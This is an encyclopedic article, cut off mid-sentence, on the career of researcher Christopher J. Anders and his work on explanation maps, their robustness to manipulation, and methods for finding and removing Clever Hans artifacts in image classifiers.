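# Christopher J. Anders: career and research in explainable machine learning

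## Education, positions and collaborators

Christopher J. Anders is a computer scientist who works on explainable machine learning, the study of how trained models such as neural networks arrive at their predictions. He earned his degrees at Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin), where he was a member of Klaus-Robert Müller's Machine Learning Group until June 2024. Since then he has been a postdoctoral researcher at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP) in Tokyo.

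Much of Anders's work examines whether people can trust explanations extracted from neural networks. With colleagues in Berlin, he showed that someone can alter a classifier to give almost any explanation they choose without changing its predictions on real data. He has also used explanations to find and correct models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. He is the first author of the paper on Zennit, a software package for computing explanations. A smaller part of his work applies machine learning to physics.

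### Studies and the Berlin years

Anders began a bachelor's degree in computer science at TU Berlin in 2012. He spent the 2014/15 academic year on exchange at Tohoku University in Sendai, Japan, where he implemented his first neural network in a course named "Individual Research Training". The network learned to tell English words from non-English ones. In BIFOLD's *How to remove biases from neural networks*, an interview he gave before leaving Berlin in 2024, Anders says that watching the network improve led him into machine learning research.

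Anders received his B.Sc. in 2016 and his M.Sc. in 2018, and worked in the Machine Learning Group from November 2018 to June 2024, according to his TU Berlin profile page, *Dr. Christopher J. Anders*. The earliest item in *Christopher J. Anders*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a June 2018 preprint on explaining the predictions of a network that processes video. Müller was a co-author of this preprint, which appeared five months before Anders started in the group.

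For most of this time Anders also belonged to the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), an AI research centre at TU Berlin that Müller directs with Volker Markl. According to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, the institute was formed by merging the Berlin Big Data Center and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning. It depended on project grants until mid-2022, when the federal government and the State of Berlin took over its funding permanently.

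It is not entirely clear when his affiliation with BIFOLD began. His former staff profile there, *Dr. Christopher J. Anders*, places him at the institute and in the Machine Learning Group since 2018, a date that fits the group better than the institute. BIFOLD first appears on his papers in December 2020, when *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) listed it alongside TU Berlin. However, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) still gave TU Berlin as his only address in a revised version dated 22 December 2020.

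### The move to RIKEN

Anders defended his doctoral thesis in early 2024 and stayed in Müller's group as a postdoctoral researcher until the summer. In July he joined Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan's Approximate Bayesian Inference Team at RIKEN AIP, part of the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Bayesian methods represent what a model has learned as probabilities over hypotheses and update them as new data arrive.

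His post is part of the Bayes-duality project, according to *Team ABI*, the staff list of Khan's Approximate Bayesian Inference Team. The project's premise is that an AI system should preserve the relevant part of its past knowledge and acquire new knowledge efficiently, so that it can adapt quickly. Its members contrast this with current deep learning, which they think relies on brute-force data collection and training. The subject is not closely related to explanation methods, though both concern what a network has learned from its training data.

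The team has since changed its name from Approximate Bayesian Inference to Adaptive Bayesian Intelligence. RIKEN was using the new name by March 2026, the date of its job notice *Seeking a Research Scientist or a Postdoctoral Researcher (25-3065)* (2026). The notice also announced that the team's parent group would become the Mathematical Intelligence Group on April 1, 2026. An undated staff list in RIKEN's *Adaptive Bayesian Intelligence Team* includes Anders as a postdoctoral researcher. The list uses the new group name, so it should be from April 2026 or later.

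### Explanation maps, gradients and relevance propagation

When a neural network gives a photograph a high score for the class "horse", an explanation map, or attribution, assigns each input feature, here each pixel, a number for how much it contributed to that score. People usually view the map as a heatmap in the shape of the picture. Researchers have many ways of computing these maps, and two recur throughout Anders's papers.

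A gradient explanation is made of derivatives. If $g(x)$ is the model's score for the input $x$, the map is

$$h(x) = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}(x),$$

so the entry for a pixel is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel's value goes up. The map is cheap to compute, but in deep networks it is often noisy. In a review that Anders co-wrote, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed a standard image network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient for the class "barbell" changed much faster from frame to frame than the prediction did.

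Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes a network's output score back, layer by layer, to the input. At each step, LRP divides a neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has two inputs, one with value 2 and weight 1.5 and the other with value 1 and weight 1, they contribute 3 and 1, and the neuron's score is 4. LRP assigns 3 to the first input and 1 to the second. A gradient explanation would assign 1.5 and 1, because it measures how sensitive the score is to each input, regardless of how large the input was.

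In the simplest version of the method, the share that neuron $j$ receives is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ has to give away. If the neuron in the example held a relevance of only 2, its inputs would get 1.5 and 0.5. Nothing is lost on the way down, provided the network has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), and Samek and colleagues compare this conservation to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. In practice researchers adjust the rule to the layer. One variant, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes it more robust in the lower layers of an image network.

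Speed is a large part of LRP's appeal for Anders's purposes, because it matters when computing a map for every picture in a dataset of, say, a million. On the image network VGG-16, Samek and colleagues computed about 204 LRP maps per second. They computed 5.8 per second with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and 2.4 with occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records the drop in the score.

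LRP also comes from Berlin, where a team under Müller and Wojciech Samek developed it in 2015, according to *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a retrospective from Samek's institute, Fraunhofer HHI. The institute presents LRP as the first method to explain the decisions of neural networks systematically. That description is generous, since Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, credit gradient explanations to papers from 2010 and 2014.

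### Clever Hans behaviour

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans got the right answers by watching the people around him and responding to their unconscious body language, not by calculating.

Machine learning researchers say a model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. They call that feature an artifact. In the best-known case, which Fraunhofer HHI recounts, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal this problem if the test pictures also have the watermark, but an explanation map can, because it highlights the watermark rather than the horse.

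Anders and colleagues point out that whether a feature is a Clever Hans artifact or a harmless clue often depends on what the user expects of the model and on expert knowledge of the subject.

### The doctoral thesis

Anders's thesis, *Debugging Learning Algorithms: Understanding and Correcting Machine Learning Models* (2024), brings this work together. Training a model for a particular job has become an everyday task for practitioners, much as programming did in the early days of software, and Anders argues that they need debugging tools as much as programmers do. A network can have billions of learned parameters, and nobody can find a fault by reading them. Anders studies how to detect and correct Clever Hans behaviour in a network.

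Anders first used LRP in a manual analysis of a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) trained on patches of video. He found signs of Clever Hans behaviour caused by the way the data had been prepared, and used this finding to improve the network's performance.

Inspection by hand does not scale to large datasets, so the next part of the thesis automates some of it. Anders extends Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the explanation maps of many samples to reveal the different strategies a model uses. A person still has to judge the clusters. Anders and his co-authors also devised Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a pair of methods that make a trained model less sensitive to an artifact once someone has identified it.

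All of this depends on explanation maps, which can mislead. The thesis goes on to show, in theory and in experiments, that a model's maps can be modified arbitrarily without changing its output on the known data. This is a problem for the earlier chapters, because a search for artifacts is only as reliable as the maps it starts from. Anders proposes a way to make explanation methods more robust. The manipulation he describes is also deliberate, and developers debugging their own networks have little reason to do it.

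The last part is software. Zennit computes the maps, CoRelAy analyses them in bulk, and ViRelAy displays the results. The abstract does not cover the physics papers that Anders had been co-writing since 2020.

### Collaborators

Going by the list in dblp, Müller co-wrote every paper on explainability that Anders published up to the end of 2021. Müller trained in mathematical physics and computer science at Karlsruhe and has held the machine learning chair at TU Berlin since 2006. He won the Leibniz Prize for 2026, which BIFOLD describes as the highest honour for researchers in Germany.

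Anders worked on the robustness of explanations within Müller's group, mainly with Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and Pan Kessel, who was also at BIFOLD. The three wrote a series of papers with Müller and various other co-authors. Dombrowski was first author of the initial 2019 paper, and Anders was third of six. Anders was first author of the 2020 fairwashing paper, and Dombrowski was first and Anders second on the December 2020 preprint. Kessel was last author each time, which in this field usually indicates the senior researcher on a project. He and Anders also worked on physics with Kim Nicoli and Shinichi Nakajima.

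Anders worked on Clever Hans detection mostly with people at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute in Berlin. Samek heads its artificial intelligence department and is also a professor at TU Berlin. Sebastian Lapuschkin and David Neumann worked in the department, while Leander Weber divided his time between HHI and TU Berlin's media technology group. The Clever Hans paper first appeared in December 2019 under a different title and without Weber as an author, but the revised version credits him and Anders with equal contributions.

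Much the same team wrote *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann et al., 2021), again with Anders as first author. Frederik Pahde and Maximilian Dreyer, from the same circle of researchers, led later papers that extended the correction methods, with Anders as third author.

Anders and Müller are the only people who worked on both the robustness papers and the Clever Hans paper, and Anders's thesis brings the two lines of research together. Grégoire Montavon of TU Berlin and BIFOLD co-wrote Anders's first paper and the 2020 review.

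### Views on bias and forecasting

In the BIFOLD interview, Anders explained the purpose of his thesis. He said that neural networks now shape many parts of daily life but rarely reveal the reasons for their predictions. Their training datasets are so large that they can easily contain "biases we are unaware of", which the networks then learn. He was therefore interested in methods that detect such biases and remove them without retraining the whole network.

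Anders was reluctant to predict where the field would be in ten years. In his first semester, in 2012, he and his fellow students had heard that a computer might need 10 to 20 years to beat a professional at the board game Go. Less than four years later, the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Anders concluded that it is very difficult to predict innovations well.

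He thought the most likely advance was a clever choice of network architecture or a better optimisation algorithm that would greatly improve neural networks' performance and efficiency and make them more practical for everyday use. He could also imagine people using computers entirely through natural language, without the delays and clumsiness of systems at the time. He found it hard to picture everyone chatting to a ticket machine in public, but still thought it plausible because nobody minds chatting to a person there.

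## Why explanation maps are fragile and how to make them more robust

Anders's debugging work relies on explanation maps, and two papers he co-wrote show that these maps can easily mislead. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that a barely visible change to an image can greatly alter its explanation map while the network's output stays almost the same. A year later, Anders and colleagues found that changing the network can have the same effect without changing the images.

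The 2019 paper attributes the fragility of explanation maps to sharp bends in the function that a network computes, which smoothing reduces. The 2020 paper attributes it to training data leaving most of the gradient undetermined, and proposes removing the undetermined part from the map.

### Curvature

Take an image, note the score $c$ that the network $g$ gives its predicted class, and consider every possible input with exactly that score. Together these inputs form a surface of constant output,

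$$S = \{p : g(p) = c\}.$$

A contour line on a hiking map is a two-dimensional version of a surface of constant score, with height corresponding to the network's score and the uphill direction to the gradient explanation. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. When a walker follows a nearly straight contour for a few steps, the uphill direction changes little. On a sharp bend, it can turn by a right angle within a few steps, although the walker's height stays the same. Similarly, where the network's surface bends sharply, two almost identical inputs with the same score can have very different explanation maps.

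Many image networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The graph of a ReLU has a kink at zero, and these kinks become corners in the surface. In their follow-up paper, Dombrowski and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) + \mathrm{relu}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

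Suppose both inputs are positive. While $x_2$ is slightly smaller than $x_1$, both units are active, the $x_2$ terms cancel, and the gradient is about (1.41, 0). Once $x_2$ is slightly larger, the second unit switches off and the gradient becomes about (0.71, 0.71). The score hardly changes at the crossing, but feature 2 goes from irrelevant to as important as feature 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes how this happens in ReLU networks generally. The prediction is piecewise linear, so the gradient map is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries.

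To put a limit on these changes, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely softplus follows the ReLU. At $x = 0$, where the ReLU is 0, softplus is about 0.69 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.007 for $\beta = 100$. Its slope, $s = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta x})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is $\beta s(1 - s)$. The product $s(1 - s)$ is largest at $s = 1/2$, so the second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$. This peak is 25 for $\beta = 100$ and 0.25 for $\beta = 1$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the curve bend less sharply. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, softplus approaches the ReLU and the peak goes to infinity too.

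For two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface of constant output, the 2019 paper proves that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le \beta C \, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $h$ is the gradient map scaled to length 1, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. In the proof, the curvature of the surface depends on the network's second derivatives divided by the length of its gradient. The second derivatives cannot exceed $\beta$ times a constant built from the weights. The gradient's direction can change along a path by at most the greatest curvature times the path's length. The theorem requires the gradient's length to stay above some minimum nearby, because the bound on the curvature involves dividing by that length.

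This bound uses distance measured along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between two points when the surface is bent. Two images that look the same may therefore be far apart by this measure. Because it is an upper bound, a large value does not show that a particular map is unstable. The proof covers only gradient maps. For LRP and similar methods, the support for smoothing comes from experiments.

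### Smoothing the explanation

The bound suggests a simple defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The user copies the trained network, keeps the weights unchanged and replaces every ReLU in the copy with softplus at a small $\beta$. A value around 1 works well in practice. The user then computes the map by the usual rules, with one forward and one backward pass through the copy. The original network still makes the prediction.

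An older method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting maps. In the 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and β-smoothing are equivalent for gradient maps of a single-layer network. The slope of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, and averaging that step over noise of the right shape gives the S-shaped slope of softplus. β-smoothing therefore gives the result that SmoothGrad approaches as the number of noisy copies grows. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, for which they report only that the two methods give visually similar maps.

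They tested the defence on a VGG-16 network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with six explanation methods that included gradients and LRP. For images with misleading maps, lowering $\beta$ step by step moved the maps back towards those of the original images under all six methods. An adversary who knows about the smoothing could target the smoothed map directly. In 100 trials of this attack, the smoothed maps were much harder to change than the ordinary ones. SmoothGrad did about as well as β-smoothing, but it needs a forward and backward pass for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, while β-smoothing needs only one.

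One objection to smoothing is that the explanation comes from a different network than the prediction. At $\beta = 1$ each softplus can differ from its ReLU by up to 0.69, and these differences pass through many layers. According to the supplement to the 2019 paper, gradient maps at small $\beta$ start to look more like LRP maps, so smoothing changes the map even when nobody has tampered with the image.

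In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) show how much a smoothed network can differ from the original. When they smoothed the units of a trained ResNet-50, its maps became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level on their ten-class dataset. β-smoothing avoids this loss of accuracy because the original network still classifies the images. But if the smoothed network cannot classify them, its maps are poor evidence about the original network, however stable they are. In the 2019 tests on VGG-16, however, β-smoothing did recover maps resembling those of the original network. How much the objection matters probably depends on the network and the choice of $\beta$.

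### Training a smoother network

Dombrowski and colleagues released the follow-up as a preprint in December 2020 and published it in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2022. They avoided the objection by using softplus during training, so that the network being explained is also the one in use. They also tested two other ways to reduce bending: weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step, and a direct penalty on the network's second derivatives.

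All three follow from a more general bound. If $H^*$ is the largest size that the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) can reach, and $L$ is the length of any path between two inputs, then

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le H^* L.$$

Unlike the 2019 bound, this one allows the output to change slightly along the way. Weight decay helps because $H^*$ depends on products of the weights. It also helps in ReLU networks, because their gradient changes only at corners and the weights limit how much it can change at each one.

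The penalty is harder to compute, since an exact Hessian takes one backward pass per pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the Hessian's size with only two backward passes. They multiply the gradient by a random vector and differentiate the result. The squared length of that derivative equals, on average, the squared size of the Hessian.

They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and added random noise to the 10,000 test images. The table shows the average correlation between the maps before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the backward pass.

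| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Network with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The plain gradient gained the most stability. LRP was already fairly stable in the ordinary network, which is reassuring for Anders's other work because he relies on it heavily.

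Some of this robustness came without any loss of accuracy. Moderate weight decay in a ReLU network raised the correlation for gradient maps from 0.32 to 0.45 and accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. In a softplus network without weight decay, the Hessian penalty raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 while accuracy stayed at about 85.6%. A much stronger penalty raised the correlation to 0.94 but reduced accuracy to 80.1%.

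The bound covers the worst possible change to an input, but these experiments used random noise, which is a much milder test than a change chosen to cause trouble.

### What training leaves undetermined

The problem in the 2020 paper arises even in a linear model, which has no curvature, so smoothing would not solve it. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers commonly assume that real data lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Training determines how a model's score changes when an input moves along this surface, but not when it moves off the surface, because there are no data there.

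A gradient map includes directions along the data manifold and directions that lead off it, and the second kind are far more numerous. Each picture in FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, has 784 pixels, but Anders and colleagues approximated the data around each picture with 30 dimensions, about 4% of the total. They proved that two models can agree at every point on the manifold, and so have identical training and test errors, while their gradients differ freely in the directions that lead off it. The result also holds for Gradient × Input and for a simple version of LRP. It depends on the manifold assumption, which they expect to hold for a wide range of machine learning tasks.

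Two features are enough to see this. Suppose feature 2 is always 0.4 times feature 1, so that all the data lie on a line. A linear model with weights (0.1, 0) gives an input the score $0.1x_1$. A model with weights (0.5, −1) gives

$$0.5x_1 - 0.4x_1 = 0.1x_1,$$

which is the same score for every input that can occur. The gradient map of a linear model is simply its weights, so one map ignores feature 2 and the other makes it the more important of the two. No test on data of this kind could tell the models apart.

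The argument also helps explain why gradient maps are often noisy. Anders and colleagues point out that training does not determine the gradient's components perpendicular to the data manifold, so these components are essentially random.

### Projection onto the data manifold

The defence is to keep only the part of the map that the data determine. At each point, the directions that stay on the manifold form a flat space called the tangent space, and Anders and colleagues project the explanation map onto it. In the example, the tangent direction is $u = (1, 0.4)$, and the projection of a map $h$ is

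$$\hat h = \frac{h \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\, u.$$

For both models, $h \cdot u = 0.1$ and $u \cdot u = 1.16$, so both maps become about (0.086, 0.034). The original maps differ by (0.4, −1), which is perpendicular to the line, so the projection removes this difference.

The drawback of this agreement is that the projected map gives feature 2 some of the credit even in the model with weights (0.1, 0), which never uses it. The map describes how the score varies across the data, so it cannot show what either model would do if the relationship between the two features changed.

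For real images, the tangent space has to be estimated. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues found each picture's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a 30-dimensional flat space to them. This works only if the neighbours are slight variations of the picture, but in CIFAR-10 a photograph's nearest neighbour may show something quite different.

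For CIFAR-10 they therefore trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. Changing the code slightly changes the reconstructed image, and the directions of greatest change are used to estimate the tangent space. The method is exact only for a perfectly trained autoencoder, and the paper offers no proof for ordinary ones. The computation took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors.

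On all three datasets, projection largely removed the differences between the maps of the original and altered networks. The projected maps were also less noisy. Changes aimed at the projected maps could still alter them, but they held up considerably better than ordinary maps. The main obstacle was applying the method to larger datasets. Anders and colleagues described estimating the tangent space for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging, and left it to future work.

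Some evidence suggests that people prefer maps of this kind. In a user study from the 2022 paper *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, participants found maps more structured and explanatory the more closely the maps followed the tangent space. However, this finding concerns how maps look to people, and a clear map can still be wrong about the model.

Anders and colleagues conclude that widely used explanation methods should not serve as proof that an algorithm makes fair and sensible decisions. Their projection does not change that conclusion, because an outside auditor would need to estimate the data manifold well and trust whoever supplied the data.

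### Progress since then

Defences against changes to the input have improved a good deal. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first guarantees for individual pixels that work with any attribution method. They divide the pixels of a map into the most important ones and the rest, then repeat this for many noisy copies of the image. If a pixel falls in the same group in more than a chosen share $\tau$ of the copies, its label is guaranteed for every change to the image smaller than

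$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Pixels that fail the test get no label. The idea is close to SmoothGrad, with a proof that holds for deep networks but a coarser map.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, a larger test than any in the Berlin papers on training and projection. LRP and RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records the effect on the score, gave the best balance of robustness and accuracy. The guarantee does not cover changes to the model, so it does not address the 2020 problem.

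Mehrpanah and colleagues also ran the worst-case tests missing from the 2022 follow-up. They scored how much a map's direction changes, from 0 for no change to a maximum of roughly 2. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.61. Training with smooth units from the start reduced this to 0.10 and lowered accuracy from 77% to 75%, so the follow-up's main idea holds up under a harder test. A curvature penalty scored 0.11 and raised accuracy to 84%, but made training about four times slower. A well-chosen high learning rate did nearly as well with almost no extra computation, scoring 0.10 with 83% accuracy. Large training steps tend to lead to solutions where small changes in the weights matter less, and the paper shows, under idealised assumptions, that this also makes the network's output bend less as the input changes.

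Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that existing measures of robustness largely ignore differences in the model's output and can count a weakness of the network against the explanation method. For example, the gradient of the toy network above does jump at the corner, so a method that reports the jump is describing the network correctly. On this view, it is better to train a smoother network than to smooth the map afterwards.

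There has been less progress on using explanations as evidence of fairness. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites Anders and colleagues among researchers who have shown that explanations can mislead auditors, and describes audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open challenge. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several ways to detect "fairwashing", the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is, but that nobody can rule it out completely in general. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations computed after training and does not inspect the model directly. The review still considers such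 audits useful, but limited in what they can guarantee.

The Berlin experiments used convolutional networks, whereas many current systems are transformers. Fragile explanations are a concern for transformers too, but to varying degrees. In the tests by Mehrpanah and colleagues, a vision transformer scored 0.11 without special measures, so its gradient maps were much more stable than those of the ResNet-50. Transformers usually have smooth units already, so it is unclear how much softplus would help. Many users of transformers look instead at attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights different parts of its input. The measures that stabilise gradient maps often failed on attention maps and sometimes made them worse. The experiments used models trained from scratch on small datasets, so the results may not hold for large pretrained transformers.

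Interpretations of language models can also be fragile. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting these models. They found that small changes to a text can greatly alter the resulting interpretations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 while barely affecting the models' internal activations.

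## Finding and removing Clever Hans behaviour

Anders's extension of SpRAy and the two ClArC methods come from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the paper he led with Weber. The preprint appeared in December 2019. The team presented a workshop version at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2020, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation*. The final article appeared online in August 2021 and in volume 77 of the journal *Information Fusion* in 2022.

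### Searching a dataset for artifacts

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. At the speed Samek and colleagues measured for LRP, a computer can produce a million explanation maps in under an hour and a half. One person looking at each map for ten seconds would need about 2,800 hours to view them all.

Checking a small sample of maps is quicker, but it can miss an artifact that appears in few images. Some artifacts are also hard to see on any single map. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the example of a colour cast, which covers the same pixels as the object. In such cases, they recommend computing the maps at a deeper layer, where the network is more likely to represent colour and shape separately.

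To apply SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, the user computes a map for every image in a class and often shrinks the maps to reduce noise. The program then builds a graph that links each map to the maps most similar to it. A common measure of the similarity between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls.

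The next step, spectral embedding, gives each map a short list of coordinates. These come from the eigenvectors of the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $S$ contains the similarities and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the sum of each row of $S$. If the graph consists of two groups with no links between them, $L$ has two independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, and both are constant within each group. All the maps in a group therefore get the same coordinates. A few weak links between the groups change these coordinates only slightly, so a standard clustering algorithm can usually still separate the groups.

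Anders and colleagues extended the method with a score, $\tau$, that measures how well the clusters in a class separate. Users can rank the classes by $\tau$ to choose which to inspect first. A person must still examine the images and maps in each cluster to decide whether the network is using an artifact, because separate clusters may be harmless. For example, a network might reasonably use different features to recognise a car from the front and from the side.

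To test the ranking, they inspected the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They found artifacts including watermarks, mannequin heads and a recurring laptop image. A high $\tau$ indicated a likely artifact, but a low $\tau$ did not rule one out. This may be because when nearly every image in a class has the same watermark, the maps form a single cluster, so there is nothing to separate.

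ImageNet comes with no list of its artifacts, so this test could not show how many the search missed. Delzer and Bender used datasets in which they knew the misleading feature. Most had only 1,000 images, and in the hardest versions just 10 images in each class broke the misleading pattern. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the misleading feature was the brightness of a plain background. It did much worse on faces with a faint or bold watermark. Of 30 unsmiling faces that it labelled as having the bold watermark, only 6 had it. When the misleading feature was the person's gender, Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels.

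Automatic clustering almost never gave Delzer and Bender usable labels, so they drew most of the clusters by hand in ViRelAy, the viewer Anders helped develop. They also knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that a user without this knowledge could have reproduced their results.

Some of the failures revealed unexpected features of the data. SpRAy grouped one set of tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and a set of face images by background colour. It may therefore be better at revealing unexpected artifacts than at labelling every image that has a known one. The correction methods need such labels, at least for a representative set of images.

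### Two ways to correct a network

ClArC represents an artifact as a direction in the network's activations, called a concept activation vector (CAV). To find it, the user takes images of one class, some with the artifact and some without, and records their activations at a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and its weights, scaled to length 1, form the vector $v$. Using a single class keeps differences between classes out of $v$.

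Both ClArC methods then change an activation $x$ by the same formula,

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z.$$

The first term removes the part of $x$ along $v$, and the second replaces it with the corresponding part of a reference activation $z$. The methods differ in their choice of $z$.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) replaces an activation's component along the artifact direction $v$ with that of $z$, the average activation of images without the artifact. Suppose that $v = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0.2, 2)$. An image with the artifact has the activation (3, 2), which becomes (0.2, 2). If the next layer computes a class score with weights (0.5, 1), the score falls from 3.5 to 2.1. An image without the artifact might have the activation (0.1, 2), and its score barely changes, from 2.05 to 2.1. The user adds this operation to the network as an extra layer, without retraining.

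Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) sets each activation's component along $v$ to the average for images with the artifact, which adds the artifact to images of every class. If that average is 2.8, both activations in the example become (2.8, 2). At first, this pushes all images towards the class that the network associates with the artifact. The user then fine-tunes the later layers on the changed activations. Because the artifact is now equally strong in every image, it no longer helps distinguish the classes, and the network has to rely on other features.

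### Results on photographs, skin lesions and faces

Anders and colleagues tested A-ClArC on artifacts from their ImageNet search. The method helped with the artifacts in the classes "jigsaw puzzle" and "carton" but had barely any effect on a watermark in the class "garbage truck". Finding an artifact and computing a direction for it therefore do not guarantee that fine-tuning will work.

Anders and his colleagues tested P-ClArC on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, some of which show a coloured band-aid next to the lesion. Adding the band-aid direction at layer 10 cut the network's predicted probability for the true class from 0.97 to 0.11. P-ClArC restored it to 0.96.

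The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the same vector both adds and removes the artifact. Adding any multiple $\alpha$ of $v$ to an activation and then projecting gives

$$(I - vv^\top)(x + \alpha v) + vv^\top z = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z,$$

since $(I - vv^\top)v = 0$. The addition disappears whatever $v$ represents, even if it has nothing to do with band-aids. The fall to 0.11 is more informative, as it shows that the network is very sensitive to this direction.

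Anders and colleagues also used heatmaps to check what the vector represents. They started LRP from $v \cdot x$, the amount of the artifact direction in an activation, instead of from a class score. If the resulting map highlights the band-aid, $v$ at least encodes information about it. This check avoids the circularity because it does not require adding the vector first.

P-ClArC did worse on Adience, a collection of face photographs, where it overcorrected and overall accuracy fell. The method changes every image, whether or not it contains the artifact, so it also removes any valid information that lies along the same direction as the artifact.

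An alternative to ClArC penalises a network during training whenever its explanation maps highlight a forbidden region. Anders and colleagues warn that this might improve the maps without changing which features the network uses, since explanations can be manipulated, as Anders's work with Dombrowski and Kessel showed. A-ClArC avoids this problem by changing the activations on which the network trains rather than its explanations.

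### Finding the right direction

Both ClArC methods depend on $v$ having the right direction. If $v$ were (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier example, P-ClArC would turn (3, 2) into about (1.21, 0.66). Much of the artifact would remain in the first feature, and the valid second feature would lose two thirds of its value.

In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), an early version of which was titled *PatClArC*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, including Anders, show why this can easily happen. A linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two sets of activations, which need not be the direction in which the artifact moves them. Suppose an artifact raises feature 1 and leaves feature 2 alone, but both features share the same random noise. Subtracting feature 2 from feature 1 cancels the noise, so a good classifier will use a direction close to (1, −1), although the artifact only acts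 along (1, 0).

Their alternative, the pattern-CAV, measures how each activation varies with the artifact label $t$:

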